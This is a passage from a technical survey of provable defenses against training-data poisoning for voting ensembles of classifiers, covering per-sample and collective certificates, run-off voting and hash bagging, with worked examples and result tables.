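Adding up the losses can overstate the damage, because two small parts may feed the same base model. Suppose part 1 feeds models 1 and 2, part 2 feeds models 2 and 3, and these three models vote "deer", "cat" and "bird". Against the rival "dog", each part has a largest possible loss of 3, so the defender subtracts 6 for the pair, which counts model 2 twice. But an attacker who poisons both parts controls only three models, and turning all three to "dog" reduces the margin of "cat" by 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 votes.

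The certificate remains valid, because overstating the damage can only make the certified budget smaller. Overstating the damage makes no difference in the twelve-model example, since the attacker can choose two equally damaging parts that share no base model. Overlaps are harder to avoid at larger budgets. With $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, twenty small parts have 640 links to base models, but these would lead to only about 530 different models if the links were random. Finding the true worst case would require searching over combinations of parts, whereas computing the sum requires only sorting a list.

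Finite Aggregation also gains little when the budget is close to its ceiling. Only a nearly unanimous prediction can survive such an attack. When the vote is that lopsided, almost every group contains only the winner's supporters, so each captured model reduces the winner's lead by the full two votes. On MNIST at a budget of 500, the certified fraction was 32.4% for Deep Partition Aggregation and 31.1% for Finite Aggregation, which used 32 times as much training.

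### Random subsamples and a small chance of error

If the small parts go to base models at random, Finite Aggregation becomes voting over random subsamples as $d$ grows without limit. Random bagging, the method of Jia and colleagues, is close to this limit. Each base model trains on $s$ examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the $m$ training examples. The certificate applies to an idealized ensemble with one base model for every possible subsample. Let $p_1$ be the share of these models that vote for the winner, and $p_2$ the share that vote for the runner-up.

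Suppose the attacker changes $r$ examples. A random subsample misses all of them with probability $(1 - r/m)^s$. In the worst case, every other subsample yields a vote that switches from the winner to the runner-up. The prediction therefore survives if

$$2\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{r}{m}\right)^{s}\right) < p_1 - p_2.$$

For CIFAR-10, $m = 50{,}000$, and we use subsamples of 1,000 images, which is also the average size of a part when there are 50. With vote shares of 60% and 24%, as in the 30–12–8 example, the largest $r$ that satisfies the inequality is 9, so the certificate covers nine changed examples. The budget of 9 from Deep Partition Aggregation covers only four, because a changed example can affect two parts. Jia and colleagues also have a formula for attackers who can only insert examples, which gives 15 here. An attacker facing random subsamples cannot steer an inserted example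 toward the winner's supporters.

Nobody can train on every possible subsample, so Jia and colleagues train 1,000 base models and estimate the vote shares from them. They use the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to put limits on an unknown proportion, and allow at most a 0.1% chance that any certificate in the test set is wrong. That chance is split across 10,000 test images with ten classes each, so each limit may have only a one in 100 million chance of failing. If the 1,000 models vote 600, 240 and 160, the observed gap between the top two shares is 36 percentage points, but the provable gap is only about 19, which cuts the certified budget roughly in half. With only 50 base models, the limits would be too wide to show that the leading class is ahead, and the method would abstain.

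Deterministic certificates have no failure probability. Wang and colleagues point out that this matters for an online service, where the number of predictions keeps growing. With probabilistic certificates, a fixed allowance for failure covers only a test set of fixed size, so the chance that at least one certificate is wrong rises as more inputs arrive.

Using separate parts instead of random draws also gives certainty with little loss of protection. Levine and Feizi consider a case with 60,000 training examples, 50 labels per base model and 200 flipped labels. Random draws would expose 15.4% of the base models to a flipped label, while separate parts would expose at most 16.7%. Chen and colleagues later developed hash bagging, which replaces the random draw in bagging with one based on a hash function.

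The amount of training depends on the subsample size. With their default settings, Jia and colleagues draw 500 images for each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 models, or ten times the dataset in total, while Deep Partition Aggregation uses the dataset once. On MNIST they draw only 30 images per model, or half the dataset in total. They also found that base models did much better on CIFAR-10 with features from a network already trained on ImageNet. The certificate then assumes that nobody poisoned that network.

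### A run-off between the top two classes

In the 30–12–8 example, the eight votes for the third class add nothing to the winner's margin. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) has the base models vote in two rounds, so that these eight also help decide between the top two classes. Each base model votes first for its favorite class, then for whichever of the two leading classes it scores higher. A model that preferred a third class can still vote in the second round because a neural network gives every class a score.

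Let the three classes be A, B and C, with ties broken in that order. Suppose five of the eight models that voted for C prefer A to B. A then wins the run-off by 35 to 15. An attacker would have to capture 11 models to make B win instead, compared with 10 under a simple majority vote.

The certificate is harder to compute because the attacker has more options. A can lose in either round:

- **A can lose the run-off.** The opponent might be B, which takes 11 captures. It might also be C, if the attacker first lifts C past B in round one, which takes 3 captures. C must then beat A head to head. If seven of B's twelve supporters prefer A to C, A leads that contest by 37 to 13, so C needs 13 captures. The same captured models can serve both purposes, so the defender takes the larger number, 13.
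- **A can miss the run-off.** For this, both B and C must overtake A in round one.

The second route needs a calculation of its own, because each vote taken from A can go to only one of the two rivals. Giving it to B reduces A's lead over B by two and A's lead over C by one. Let $T(i, j)$ be the number of captures needed to erase leads of $i$ and $j$, where a lead includes one extra point if A would win the tie. When both leads are at least 2,

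$$T(i, j) = 1 + \min\{\,T(i-2,\, j-1),\; T(i-1,\, j-2)\,\}.$$

When either lead is 1 or less, the attacker can concentrate on the other, and $T$ is half of the larger lead, rounded up. The defender computes $T$ by dynamic programming, filling in a table from the smallest leads upward. In the example, the leads are 19 and 23, and $T(19, 23) = 14$. The attacker gives five votes to B and nine to C, which leaves A with 16 and its rivals with 17 each. Considering only the harder rival would have given 12.

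A successful attack needs at least 11 captures, so the certified budget is 10, one more than with a simple majority vote. Rezaei and colleagues also combine the run-off with Finite Aggregation. The dynamic program doesn't apply to overlapping groups, so they instead bound the sum of the two leads, which shrinks by at most three for each captured supporter of the winner. They leave open how to certify a run-off among randomly subsampled models.

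The run-off helps in this example because more than half of C's supporters prefer A to B. If only two of the eight did, A would win by 32 to 18 and the certified budget would fall to 7. With the run-off, Rezaei and colleagues found slightly lower accuracy without an attack and slightly lower certified fractions at some small budgets. The method needs no extra training, but the defender must keep every base model's scores as well as its vote.

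### Results from 2020 to 2023

Rezaei and colleagues tested the deterministic methods on the same three datasets. They also tried an anonymous reviewer's suggestion to train several models on each part with different random seeds, average their scores, and count the group as one voter. The table gives certified fractions in percent.

| Method | Training cost | MNIST, $k$ = 1,200, budget 400 | CIFAR-10, $k$ = 50, budget 15 | CIFAR-10, $k$ = 250, budget 20 | GTSRB, $k$ = 100, budget 20 |
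|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Partition Aggregation (2020) | 1× | 61.8 | 33.5 | 34.0 | 22.8 |
| Finite Aggregation (2022) | 16× | 62.4 | 34.6 | 37.6 | 26.0 |
| Deep Partition Aggregation with run-off (2023) | 1× | 65.4 | 36.0 | 37.9 | 26.9 |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off (2023) | 16× | 65.3 | 37.1 | 40.7 | 28.9 |
| Averaged seeds (2023) | 16× | 67.3 | 39.3 | 36.4 | 27.5 |
| Averaged seeds with run-off (2023) | 16× | 69.7 | 41.5 | 39.5 | 30.6 |

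In all four settings, Deep Partition Aggregation with the run-off beats Finite Aggregation and takes a sixteenth of the training time, though Finite Aggregation is sometimes slightly ahead at smaller budgets. For CIFAR-10 with $k = 250$, Rezaei and colleagues report about 3 hours of training on one processor, against 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation. When they retrained the CIFAR-10 ensembles with $k = 50$ several times, the certified fractions varied by only about 0.2 percentage points, so most of the differences in the table are too large to be training noise.

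Finite Aggregation does somewhat better with $d = 32$ than the table shows. Wang and colleagues measured gains over Deep Partition Aggregation of up to 3.1 percentage points on MNIST, 3.9 on CIFAR-10 and 4.8 on GTSRB, with no loss of accuracy when there was no attack.

The abstract of *Run-Off Election* reports much larger improvements, of up to 27 points over the previous best. That figure comes from CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$ and a budget of 20, where averaging 32 models per part and adding a run-off raised the certified fraction from 19.9% to 47.6%. Averaging alone reached 47.0%, so the run-off added less than one point. Puzzlingly, averaging 32 models per part instead of 16 raised the certified fraction from 26.0% to 47.0% in this setting, but only from 56.7% to 57.4% on GTSRB with the same $k$ and budget. The gain of about 8 points with 16 models is a safer guide to what averaging and a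 run-off can achieve together.

Random bagging did less well on CIFAR-10. According to Wang and colleagues, its certified fraction was below 40% at a budget of 10 and below 25% at 20, whereas Deep Partition Aggregation reached 46% and 34%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to random bagging because its budget covers that many changes to existing examples, as well as insertions and deletions. If the attacker can only insert examples, the comparison is fair when the defender uses the general certificate, but the insertion-only formula would give random bagging a larger budget.

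### Have newer methods overtaken these?

No per-sample method from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced voting over separate parts as a defense against insertions and deletions in image data. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) still describe it as the state of the art for images. Recent work has mostly applied the same calculation to other kinds of data. Ghitu and Wicker use the vote margin, including the tie rule, for language models. Lai and colleagues use Deep Partition Aggregation as a baseline for LeFCert.

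Label flips are the exception, because with robust base models Mohgaonkar and colleagues obtain stronger guarantees from a few parts than vote counting gives with many parts.

Gosch and colleagues extend the half-margin rule to data whose examples depend on one another, such as the nodes and connections of a network. The rule still works if tampering with one item cannot change which part another item goes to. If one poisoned item can reach up to $q$ parts, the defender divides the certified budget by $q$ and rounds down. A budget of 9 becomes 3 when each item can reach three parts.

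The harder problem with networks is a shortage of data. Gosch and colleagues tried the method on Cora-ML, a standard network dataset with seven classes. With 281 parts, each base model had an average of four labeled nodes, fewer than the number of classes. Even with 80 parts, the ensemble's accuracy was about 40%, compared with 79% for a single model trained on everything. Dividing up the connections instead worked no better, because beyond about 50 parts hardly any nodes remained connected.

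The remedy is to generate additional training data separately for each part. To add labels, the defender spreads the known ones to neighboring nodes, trains a model on the result, and adopts its most confident predictions as further labels. To add connections, the defender trains a model to predict which ones are missing. Both steps use only the part's own labels or connections, together with data the attacker is assumed unable to change. A poisoned label or connection therefore still affects only one base model, and the half-margin certificate holds without modification. The method requires extra training for every part before the defender trains its base model.

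## Computing one certificate for a whole test set

You can compute a per-sample certificate from the vote counts for one test point. To compute a collective certificate, you have to find the one set of base models whose capture changes the most predictions, and capturing that set may do great damage on one test point and none on another. Chen and colleagues were the first to solve this problem for voting ensembles in general. They wrote it as an integer program, an optimization problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, so that standard software (a solver) can search for the answer.

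They credit the only earlier collective certificate against poisoning to Jia, Liu, Cao and Gong (2022). It covers radius-nearest-neighbor classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the training examples within a fixed distance of it. The certificate relies on the fact that a poisoned example can vote on two inputs only if it is within that distance of both, so it cannot affect two inputs that are more than twice that distance apart. This limit does not apply to voting ensembles, because a captured base model votes on every input.

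### The search as an integer program

Suppose the parts of the training data don't overlap, so an attacker with a budget of $r$ can capture at most $r$ of the $k$ base models. Let $a_j$ be 1 if the attacker captures base model $j$ and 0 otherwise. The budget constraint is then $\sum_j a_j \le r$.

For each test point $x_i$, let $c_i$ be the class that wins without an attack, $n_i(c)$ the number of votes for class $c$, and $f_j(x_i)$ the vote of base model $j$. Captured models that backed the winner can withdraw their votes, which leaves the winner with

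$$n_i(c_i) - \sum_{j} a_j\,\mathbf{1}[f_j(x_i) = c_i].$$

Captured models that did not already back a rival $c'$ can switch to it, which brings the rival up to

$$n_i(c') + \sum_{j} a_j\,\mathbf{1}[f_j(x_i) \ne c'].$$

This formula gives every captured vote to $c'$. The attacker could not do that for two rivals at once, but needs only one of them to win. Subtracting one expression from the other shows how much each captured model takes off the winner's lead over $c'$:

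$$w_{ij}(c') = \mathbf{1}[f_j(x_i) = c_i] + \mathbf{1}[f_j(x_i) \ne c'].$$

These are the weights from Finite Aggregation: two votes of margin for a captured model that backed the winner, one if it backed a third class, and none if it already backed $c'$. To make $c'$ win, the attacker must remove a total of

$$m_i(c') = n_i(c_i) - n_i(c') + \mathbf{1}[c_i < c'],$$

where the last term adds a vote if the winner would win a tie.

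Two more sets of unknowns complete the program. Let $z_i(c')$ be 1 if the attack lets $c'$ win on $x_i$, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the prediction on $x_i$ changes at all. The solver then has to

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize} \quad & \sum_{i} e_i \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_{j} a_j \le r, \\
& \sum_{j} w_{ij}(c')\, a_j \;\ge\; m_i(c')\, z_i(c') \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and every rival } c', \\
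& e_i \le \sum_{c'} z_i(c') \quad \text{for every } i, \\
& \text{all unknowns equal to 0 or 1.}
\end{aligned}
$$

The second constraint lets $z_i(c')$ be 1 only if the captured models remove enough margin, and has no effect when $z_i(c')$ is 0. The third lets the solver count a prediction as changed only if at least one rival can win it. The maximum is $L_{\text{once}}$ under the full-control assumption, and the certificate is the number of test points minus this maximum.

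For simplicity, Chen and colleagues leave the tie rule out of their full version of the program. Every tie then counts as a win for the attacker, which is safe but may reduce the number of certified predictions.

With 50 base models, 10,000 test points and ten classes, the program has about 100,000 unknowns. Chen and colleagues shrink it by dropping every prediction whose margin is too large for the attacker to overcome. In their CIFAR-10 experiment with 50 base models and a budget of 5, only 2,732 of the 10,000 predictions could change, which reduces the program to about 27,000 unknowns.

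### Five base models and three classes

Suppose five base models classify three photographs as cat, dog or fox, and ties go to the class that comes first alphabetically. On each photograph, cat and dog get two votes each and fox gets one, so cat wins the tie. The numbers in brackets show how many votes the attacker removes from cat's lead over dog by capturing the model.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Predictions changed by capturing this model |
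|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | cat (2) | dog (0) | fox (1) | 2 |
| Model B | cat (2) | fox (1) | dog (0) | 2 |
| Model C | fox (1) | cat (2) | dog (0) | 2 |
| Model D | dog (0) | cat (2) | cat (2) | 2 |
| Model E | dog (0) | dog (0) | cat (2) | 1 |

The attacker must reduce cat's lead over dog by one vote for dog to win, or its lead over fox by two votes for fox to win. With a budget of one, the attacker can therefore make dog win by capturing a model that voted "cat" or "fox". Capturing a model that voted "dog" is not enough, because it cannot reduce cat's lead over dog and can reduce cat's lead over fox by only one vote.

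Each of the three photographs is vulnerable on its own, so counting per-sample certificates gives zero. But no single capture changes more than two of the predictions, so the collective certificate guarantees that at least one stays the same.

Capturing either model B or model C changes the predictions for both photo 1 and photo 2. Model C can change the prediction for photo 1 even though it did not vote "cat" there. A program that counted only captured votes for the winner would find at most one changed prediction across the two photographs, because no base model voted "cat" on both.

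The program must also check every rival, including those behind the runner-up. Suppose the attacker has a budget of two and captures D and E. Both already voted "dog" on photo 1, so the attacker cannot use them to reduce cat's lead over dog. But the attacker can switch both votes to "fox", which then wins by three votes to two. A per-sample certificate can ignore this possibility because an attacker targeting only photo 1 would find it easier to help the runner-up. An attacker with several targets may capture D and E to change other predictions, and then use them to change the prediction for photo 1 as well.

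### In what sense the result is tight

Chen and colleagues prove that no method can certify more predictions from the same votes under the full-control assumption. No attack can do more damage than the program's maximum, because $r$ insertions or deletions alter at most $r$ parts, and the program covers every such set of parts with the worst possible votes. An attacker can also reach that maximum by taking the most damaging set of parts and inserting into each one a new example that the hash function sends there. Under full control, the base models trained on those parts then vote as the attacker wishes.

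The maximum is exact only if the solver finishes. As it runs, a solver tracks the damage done by the best attack it has found and a proven upper limit on the damage any attack can do. It stops when the two numbers meet. If time runs out first, the certificate must use the upper limit, because an attack more damaging than the best one found may exist. Suppose the solver has found an attack that changes 900 of 10,000 predictions and has proved that no attack can change more than 1,300. The certificate then guarantees that at least 8,700 predictions will stay the same, not 9,100.

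### Why the search is hard

The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Chen and colleagues argue for this by rewriting the problem as an integer program and noting that integer programming is NP-hard in general. This doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because one can also write easy problems, such as finding the largest number in a list, as integer programs. A proof would have to show that a method for solving this problem would also solve another problem already known to be hard.

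One short construction that does this has two classes, an odd number $k$ of base models and a budget of $(k-1)/2$ captures, with exactly two base models voting against the winner on each test point. Capturing one of these dissenters gains the attacker nothing on that point. The attacker can still change the prediction if the captures include one dissenter, but not if they include both. With seven base models and a 5–2 vote, for example, three captures that include one dissenter make the vote 3–4, while three that include both make it 4–3 and leave the prediction unchanged.

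To change every prediction, the attacker therefore needs $(k-1)/2$ base models that don't include both dissenters from any test point. We can draw each base model as a dot and join two dots with a line if those models are the dissenters on some test point. The attacker then needs $(k-1)/2$ dots with no lines between them. This is the independent-set problem, which is NP-hard even when the set must contain about half of the dots.

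The construction uses a budget that grows with the number of base models. When the budget is small, trying every set is often practical. Fifty base models contain about 2.1 million sets of five. Testing each set against the 2,732 vulnerable CIFAR-10 predictions takes about 5.8 billion checks, which an ordinary computer can manage. With a budget of 10, there are 10.3 billion sets, so a solver that can rule out many sets at once becomes necessary.

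In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the solver found the exact answer within 100 seconds for two-class datasets with 20 or 40 base models. For ten-class image datasets with 50 or 100 base models, it did not finish within the limit of two seconds per vulnerable prediction. The number of certified predictions rose slowly with solving time, roughly as its logarithm.

### Splitting the test set into batches

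To save time, Chen and colleagues split the test set into batches and solve the program for each batch separately. Let $L_b$ be the largest number of predictions in batch $b$ that a single attack can change. A single corrupted dataset changes at most $L_b$ predictions in each batch $b$, so it changes at most $\sum_b L_b$ in the whole test set. This sum is therefore a valid certificate, though looser than one computed for the whole test set at once.

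In the five-model example, putting photos 1 and 2 in one batch and photo 3 in another gives $2 + 1 = 3$ changed predictions. This loses the guarantee that one prediction stays unchanged, because the attacker can now capture B for one batch and D for the other. Capturing any single model would not change all three predictions. With batches of one photo, the method is equivalent to counting per-sample certificates.

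If the solver finishes every batch, merging batches never weakens the certificate. When time is limited, the solver may find only a loose limit for larger batches, so smaller ones may give better results. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 50 base models, Chen and colleagues got the best results from batches of 75 at an attacker budget of 10 and batches of 200 at a budget of 20. They explain that an attacker with a large budget can easily change nearly every prediction in a small batch.

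The inequality holds for any way of dividing the test set, so a defender may look at the votes before choosing the batches. Grouping predictions is useful when they depend on different base models, because an attacker cannot easily change them together. It helps little if the same few captures would change them all.

### Hash bagging

Random bagging makes the search much larger, because one training example may reach several base models and the attacker's choice is about examples instead of parts. Let $p_t$ be 1 if the attacker changes training example $t$. The budget constraint becomes

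$$\sum_{t} p_t \le r, \qquad a_j \le \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{subsample } j} p_t \quad \text{for every } j,$$

so the attacker captures a base model only by changing at least one example in its subsample. The rest of the program is the same. With 50,000 training images, there are now 50,000 yes-or-no choices for the attacker instead of 50. This version also covers only changes to existing examples, not insertions.

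Random subsamples are also fragile when there are few of them. If 50 base models each train on 1,000 of 50,000 images, an image lands in one subsample on average, but by chance about two dozen images land in six or more. Five such images could together be in the training data of up to 30 of the 50 base models, and an attacker who controls more than half the votes can change every prediction. With these settings, Chen and colleagues could not certify any CIFAR-10 predictions for random bagging at a budget of 5.

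Their remedy, hash bagging, replaces the random draw with hash functions. Suppose the defender wants 40 base models that each train on 5% of the data. One hash function splits the dataset into 20 parts, one for each of the first 20 models. A different hash function splits the whole dataset into another 20 parts for the other 20 models. Inserting or deleting an example changes one part in each split, so it affects exactly two base models.

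The program then needs only one unknown per base model again, with a separate budget constraint for each split:

$$\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{split } l} a_j \le r \quad \text{for every split } l.$$

These constraints let the attacker choose the affected parts in each split independently. An attacker who inserts new examples can nearly do this in practice. With two splits of 20 parts, about one candidate example in 400 lands in any chosen pair of parts, so the attacker can keep trying candidates until one does. An attacker who can only delete examples is limited to those already in the dataset, so the certificate may be looser in that case.

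If the defender needs only one split, hash bagging is the same as Deep Partition Aggregation. Chen and colleagues found this setting the most robust. When they added base models beyond the first split, each poisoned example could affect more of them, and the extra votes did not make up for this. Without an attack, hash bagging was about as accurate as random bagging.

### Ooi's program for other kinds of ensemble

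Chen and colleagues assume a simple majority vote and full control of captured models. Ooi set out to cover run-off voting, overlapping parts, and base models that can withstand some poisoned examples on their own. In the thesis's program, $a_j$ is the number of poisoned examples in part $j$, which may be more than one. Let $G_i$ be the number of captures that prediction $i$ can survive according to its per-sample certificate, and $R_j(x_i)$ the number of poisoned examples that base model $j$ can withstand on $x_i$. The program counts prediction $i$ as changed if

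$$G_i < \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[a_j > R_j(x_i)], \qquad \text{where } \sum_j a_j = r.$$

Predictions that are wrong without an attack have $G_i = -1$, so they always count as errors.

This condition does not include the votes of the individual base models. If the base models have no known robustness of their own, every $R_j(x_i)$ is zero, and the sum is the number of parts that contain a poisoned example, which is the same for every test point. The attacker maximizes this number by putting each poisoned example in a different part, which brings it to $r$ if there are at least $r$ parts. The program then counts every prediction with $G_i < r$ as changed. These are exactly the predictions without a per-sample certificate for a budget of $r$, so the program gives the same result as counting per-sample certificates, however the votes are distributed.

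Ooi's example of three base models and three photographs shows the problem. Each prediction wins by two votes to one, so every $G_i$ is zero and the program counts capturing any one model as changing all three predictions. It gives a certified accuracy of 0%, while the correct collective result, shown in a diagram in the thesis, is 33%.

A safe repair to the printed program uses the weights of two, one and zero, and checks every rival. Counting a captured model only on test points where it backed the winner also works with two classes, because every vote goes either to the winner or to its only rival. With three or more classes, that repair could certify predictions that an attacker can change, as photos 1 and 2 of the five-model example show. The printed program is only pessimistic, so its failure is less serious.

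### Run-off voting and overlapping parts

Ooi covers run-off voting by taking $G_i$ from the run-off's per-sample certificate, which is one number for each prediction. That number contains no information about which base models matter in each round, so the program again cannot determine whether the same captures would change several predictions.

The thesis's formula for losing the second round also appears to contain a misprint. It takes half the winner's votes among models whose first choice was either finalist, without subtracting the challenger's votes. In the earlier example of 30, 12 and 8 votes, where A won the run-off by 35 to 15, the formula gives 15 captures instead of 11. The certified budget would then be 13, although an attacker could change the prediction with 11 captures. Rezaei and colleagues' original formula does not have this problem.

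A sound collective program needs separate conditions for losing a run-off in the first round and in the second. For the winner to lose to a rival in the second round, the captured models must move that rival past the original runner-up, unless the rival is the runner-up, and must also erase the winner's head-to-head lead over it. Each captured model that prefers the winner can cut this lead by two votes, and other models can't reduce it. For the winner to lose in the first round, the captured models must erase the sum of its leads over two rivals. A captured model can cut this sum by at most three votes if it supported the winner, by at most one if it supported none of these three classes, and not at all if it supported either rival.

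Every successful attack meets one of these sets of conditions, so a program that counts every prediction that meets one of them misses no successful attack. It may be too pessimistic about the first round, because an attack can erase the sum of the two leads without erasing both.

For overlapping parts, Ooi uses the Finite Aggregation method of Wang and colleagues, in which each small part of the data is used to train $d$ base models. The thesis adds up the poisoned examples that reach each base model and requires the total to equal the budget. But one poisoned example reaches $d$ models, so it adds $d$ to the total. With $d = 16$ and a budget of 10, even one poisoned example would exceed the budget, so the constraint would have no solution. The budget should instead limit the number of poisoned small parts.

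Chen and colleagues' program for random bagging already handles ensembles with overlap, although Ooi describes their method as limited to ensembles without it. The defender only has to let $p_t$ stand for a small part instead of a single training example. Each captured base model then counts once, even if it trains on several poisoned parts. This removes the double counting in the original Finite Aggregation certificate, so it can improve the result even for a single prediction. However, the search is larger, with 800 small parts and 800 base models when $k = 50$ and $d = 16$.

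Ooi's condition does depend on the test point when base models have robustness of their own, because $R_j(x_i)$ can then vary. The program could then give a better result than the per-sample count. It still uses one threshold for each base model and test point, even though switching a model from cat to dog may take fewer poisoned examples than switching it from cat to fox. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' program for label flips uses a separate threshold for each base model and target class. A collective version would need a threshold for each combination of base model, target class and test point.

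### What the thesis's experiments computed

Ooi reports clear gains from collective certification. For CIFAR-10 with 50 base models and a budget of 10, the result rose from 46.3% with predictions certified one at a time to 54.3% with batches of 400. But every $R_j(x_i)$ was zero in these experiments, and the printed program would then give 46.3% for any batch size, so the experiments must have used a different program.

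The thesis does not explain the difference, but it links to a public code repository, multi-sample-certification. Running that code on photos 1 and 2 of the five-model example, with a budget of one, would be a useful check. The correct answer is two changed predictions. If the code returns one, it ignores votes for third classes, and the reported gains could be too large.

Ghitu and Wicker later published a program for certifying a group of predictions. Wicker supervised Ooi's thesis, but we can't tell from the later paper what Ooi ran. The later program uses the weights of two, one and zero, so its result depends on how each base model voted. Two details of the printed program conflict with the accompanying text. One condition lets a captured model count only if it already voted for the challenger, which contradicts the correct statement in the proof that such models are of no use to the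 attacker. The formula that is meant to give the share of predictions that survive instead gives the share that change.

A more serious problem is that the program considers only the runner-up as a challenger. Take photo 1 from the five-model example and add three photographs. Model A alone votes "dog" on the first, B alone on the second and C alone on the third, while the other four models vote "cat" each time. With a budget of two, an attacker who captures D and E changes the three new predictions to "dog" and photo 1 to "fox", so none of the four survives. The program would not count the change to "fox". Every other pair of models includes A, B or C and so fails to change at least one of the new predictions. The program would therefore find at most three changed predictions and wrongly certify that at least one survives. Adding a constraint for every rival, as Chen and colleagues do, fixes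 this.

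## How much tighter the test-set certificates are in experiments

With 50 base models on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 10, Chen and colleagues certified 4,705 of 10,000 test images as correct when they certified each image separately, and 5,113 with a collective certificate. Ooi repeated the comparison three years later with an almost identical ensemble, and the count rose from 4,630 to 5,434. That gain of 804 images is about twice the 408 that Chen and colleagues found.

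### Four datasets

Chen and colleagues used two tabular datasets and two image datasets, each with 10,000 test points. Bank records whether customers accepted an offer, and Electricity records whether a price went up or down. Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The base models were simple statistical classifiers for the tables and small neural networks for the images. The experiments involved no attacks on the ensembles, because a certificate can be computed from the trained models' votes alone.

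The table shows how many of the 10,000 test points are provably correct under each method. In every row, the training data is split once into parts that don't overlap.

| Dataset | Base models | Budget | Correct without attack | Per-sample | Collective, undivided | Collective, in batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 20 | 1 | 8,020 | 7,788 | 7,831 | not needed |
| Bank | 20 | 5 | 8,020 | 3,817 | 3,881 | not needed |
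| Electricity | 20 | 1 | 7,739 | 7,681 | 7,701 | not needed |
| Electricity | 20 | 5 | 7,739 | 7,362 | 7,458 | not needed |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 5 | 8,966 | 8,635 | 8,719 | 8,716 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50 | 10 | 8,966 | 8,246 | 8,327 | 8,385 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 5 | 6,996 | 5,864 | 5,985 | 6,147 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 6,996 | 4,705 | 4,848 | 5,113 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20 | 6,996 | 1,961 | 2,007 | 2,234 |
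| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | 6,254 | 4,571 | 4,650 | 4,841 |

The gains are modest, at most about four percentage points in these rows and less than one on the tabular data. They look larger as a share of the correct predictions that lack a per-sample certificate. On CIFAR-10 with 50 models and a budget of 10, there are 2,291 of these, and the collective certificate proves that one attack can make at most 1,883 of them wrong, which is 18% fewer. On Electricity with a budget of one, only 58 correct predictions are vulnerable, and the collective certificate proves that at least 20 of them (34%) stay correct under any single attack. With two classes and a budget of one, it could never prove this for more than half.

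On CIFAR-10, the collective certificate gave its largest gain for random bagging, raising the result for 50 models from 2,621 to 3,335 at the smallest budget tested. But hash bagging reached 6,305 in the same test with per-sample certificates alone, so how the defender split the data mattered far more than the choice of certificate.

### Why batches beat the undivided program

With unlimited time, the undivided program would give the best result, but on CIFAR-10 it gave the worse of the two collective results because the solver ran out of time. Chen and colleagues allowed the solver two seconds per vulnerable prediction, or two and a half minutes for a batch of 75. The solver has more time in total for the undivided program, but must handle thousands of predictions at once.

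When the solver stops early, the certificate has to use the solver's upper limit on the damage, which can be too high. Solvers usually get their first upper limit by dropping the rule that the unknowns must be whole numbers, so the attacker may capture a fifth of each of the 50 base models instead of ten whole ones. Take a prediction with 30, 12 and 8 votes, where the winner also wins ties. Capturing a fifth of every model removes 13.6 of the 19 votes of margin needed for the runner-up to win, and 14.4 of the 23 needed for the third class. The relaxed program counts these as 72% and 63% of a successful attack, adds them, and treats the prediction as changed because the total exceeds 100%.

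This happens regardless of which models cast which votes, so the first upper limit can miss the conflicts that a collective certificate is meant to use. The solver recovers them by branching. It fixes one base model as captured or not captured, recomputes the limit for each case, and goes on to the next model. It can branch much further in the time allowed with 75 predictions than with 4,680.

Chen and colleagues tested different batch sizes on randomly chosen batches of vulnerable CIFAR-10 predictions, again with 50 models and a budget of 10. The solver certified that 7.7% of the predictions in a batch of 50 would survive, 10.7% in a batch of 75, 9.5% in a batch of 100 and 5.8% in a batch of 200. With the undivided program, it certified 2.5%. Each batch figure is an average over only six batches, so 75 may not be better than 50 or 100, but the decline beyond 100 is fairly clear. When the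 time limit was removed, larger batches gave better results, as the theory predicts.

The Fashion-MNIST results fit the same explanation. With a budget of 5, only 331 correct predictions are vulnerable, and the undivided program did slightly better than batching. With a budget of 10, 720 are vulnerable, and batching did better by 58 predictions. The undivided program's result improves too slowly with solving time for a longer run to help much.

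### An exact comparison at a budget of one

With a budget of one, the attacker can poison only one part of the training data, so Wang and colleagues tried every part instead of using the solver. For each part, they counted how many correct predictions the attacker could spoil by poisoning it. The results are exact under the full-control assumption.

For Deep Partition Aggregation on CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, the certified fraction was 67.85% and the certified accuracy was 68.79%. The ensemble was 70.15% accurate without an attack, so 2.30% of the test images were vulnerable, and the collective certificate guaranteed that 41% of those would stay correct. On the GTSRB traffic signs, also with 50 parts, the certified fraction was 87.61% and the certified accuracy was 87.99%, so the guarantee covered about a third of the vulnerable images. On MNIST with 1,200 parts there was no gain, because only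 four of the 10,000 digits were vulnerable and a single poisoned part could change all four.

The gap narrows when the parts overlap. With Finite Aggregation and each small part feeding 32 base models, the CIFAR-10 figures were 68.92% for the per-prediction certificate and 69.34% for the collective one. Fewer images were vulnerable under the per-prediction certificate, and the collective certificate saved a smaller share of them (28%). This is probably because 32 models are a fairly representative sample of the whole ensemble, so poisoning one small part affects an image in much the same way as poisoning another, which leaves fewer conflicts for the collective certificate to use.

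Trying every part is quick for a budget of one, but trying every combination soon becomes impractical as the budget grows. The overlapping ensemble has 1,600 small parts, so a budget of two already requires checking about 1.3 million pairs.

### Ooi's larger gains

Ooi used the same network design as Levine and Feizi, and tested on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and MNIST. On CIFAR-10, with 50 base models and a simple majority vote, Ooi's results compare with those of Chen and colleagues as follows, in percent of the test set.

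| Budget | Chen and colleagues: per-sample → collective | Gain | Ooi: per-sample → collective | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.64 → 61.47 | 2.83 | 58.71 → 63.79 | 5.08 |
| 10 | 47.05 → 51.13 | 4.08 | 46.30 → 54.34 | 8.04 |
| 20 | 19.61 → 22.34 | 2.73 | 19.46 → 23.99 | 4.53 |

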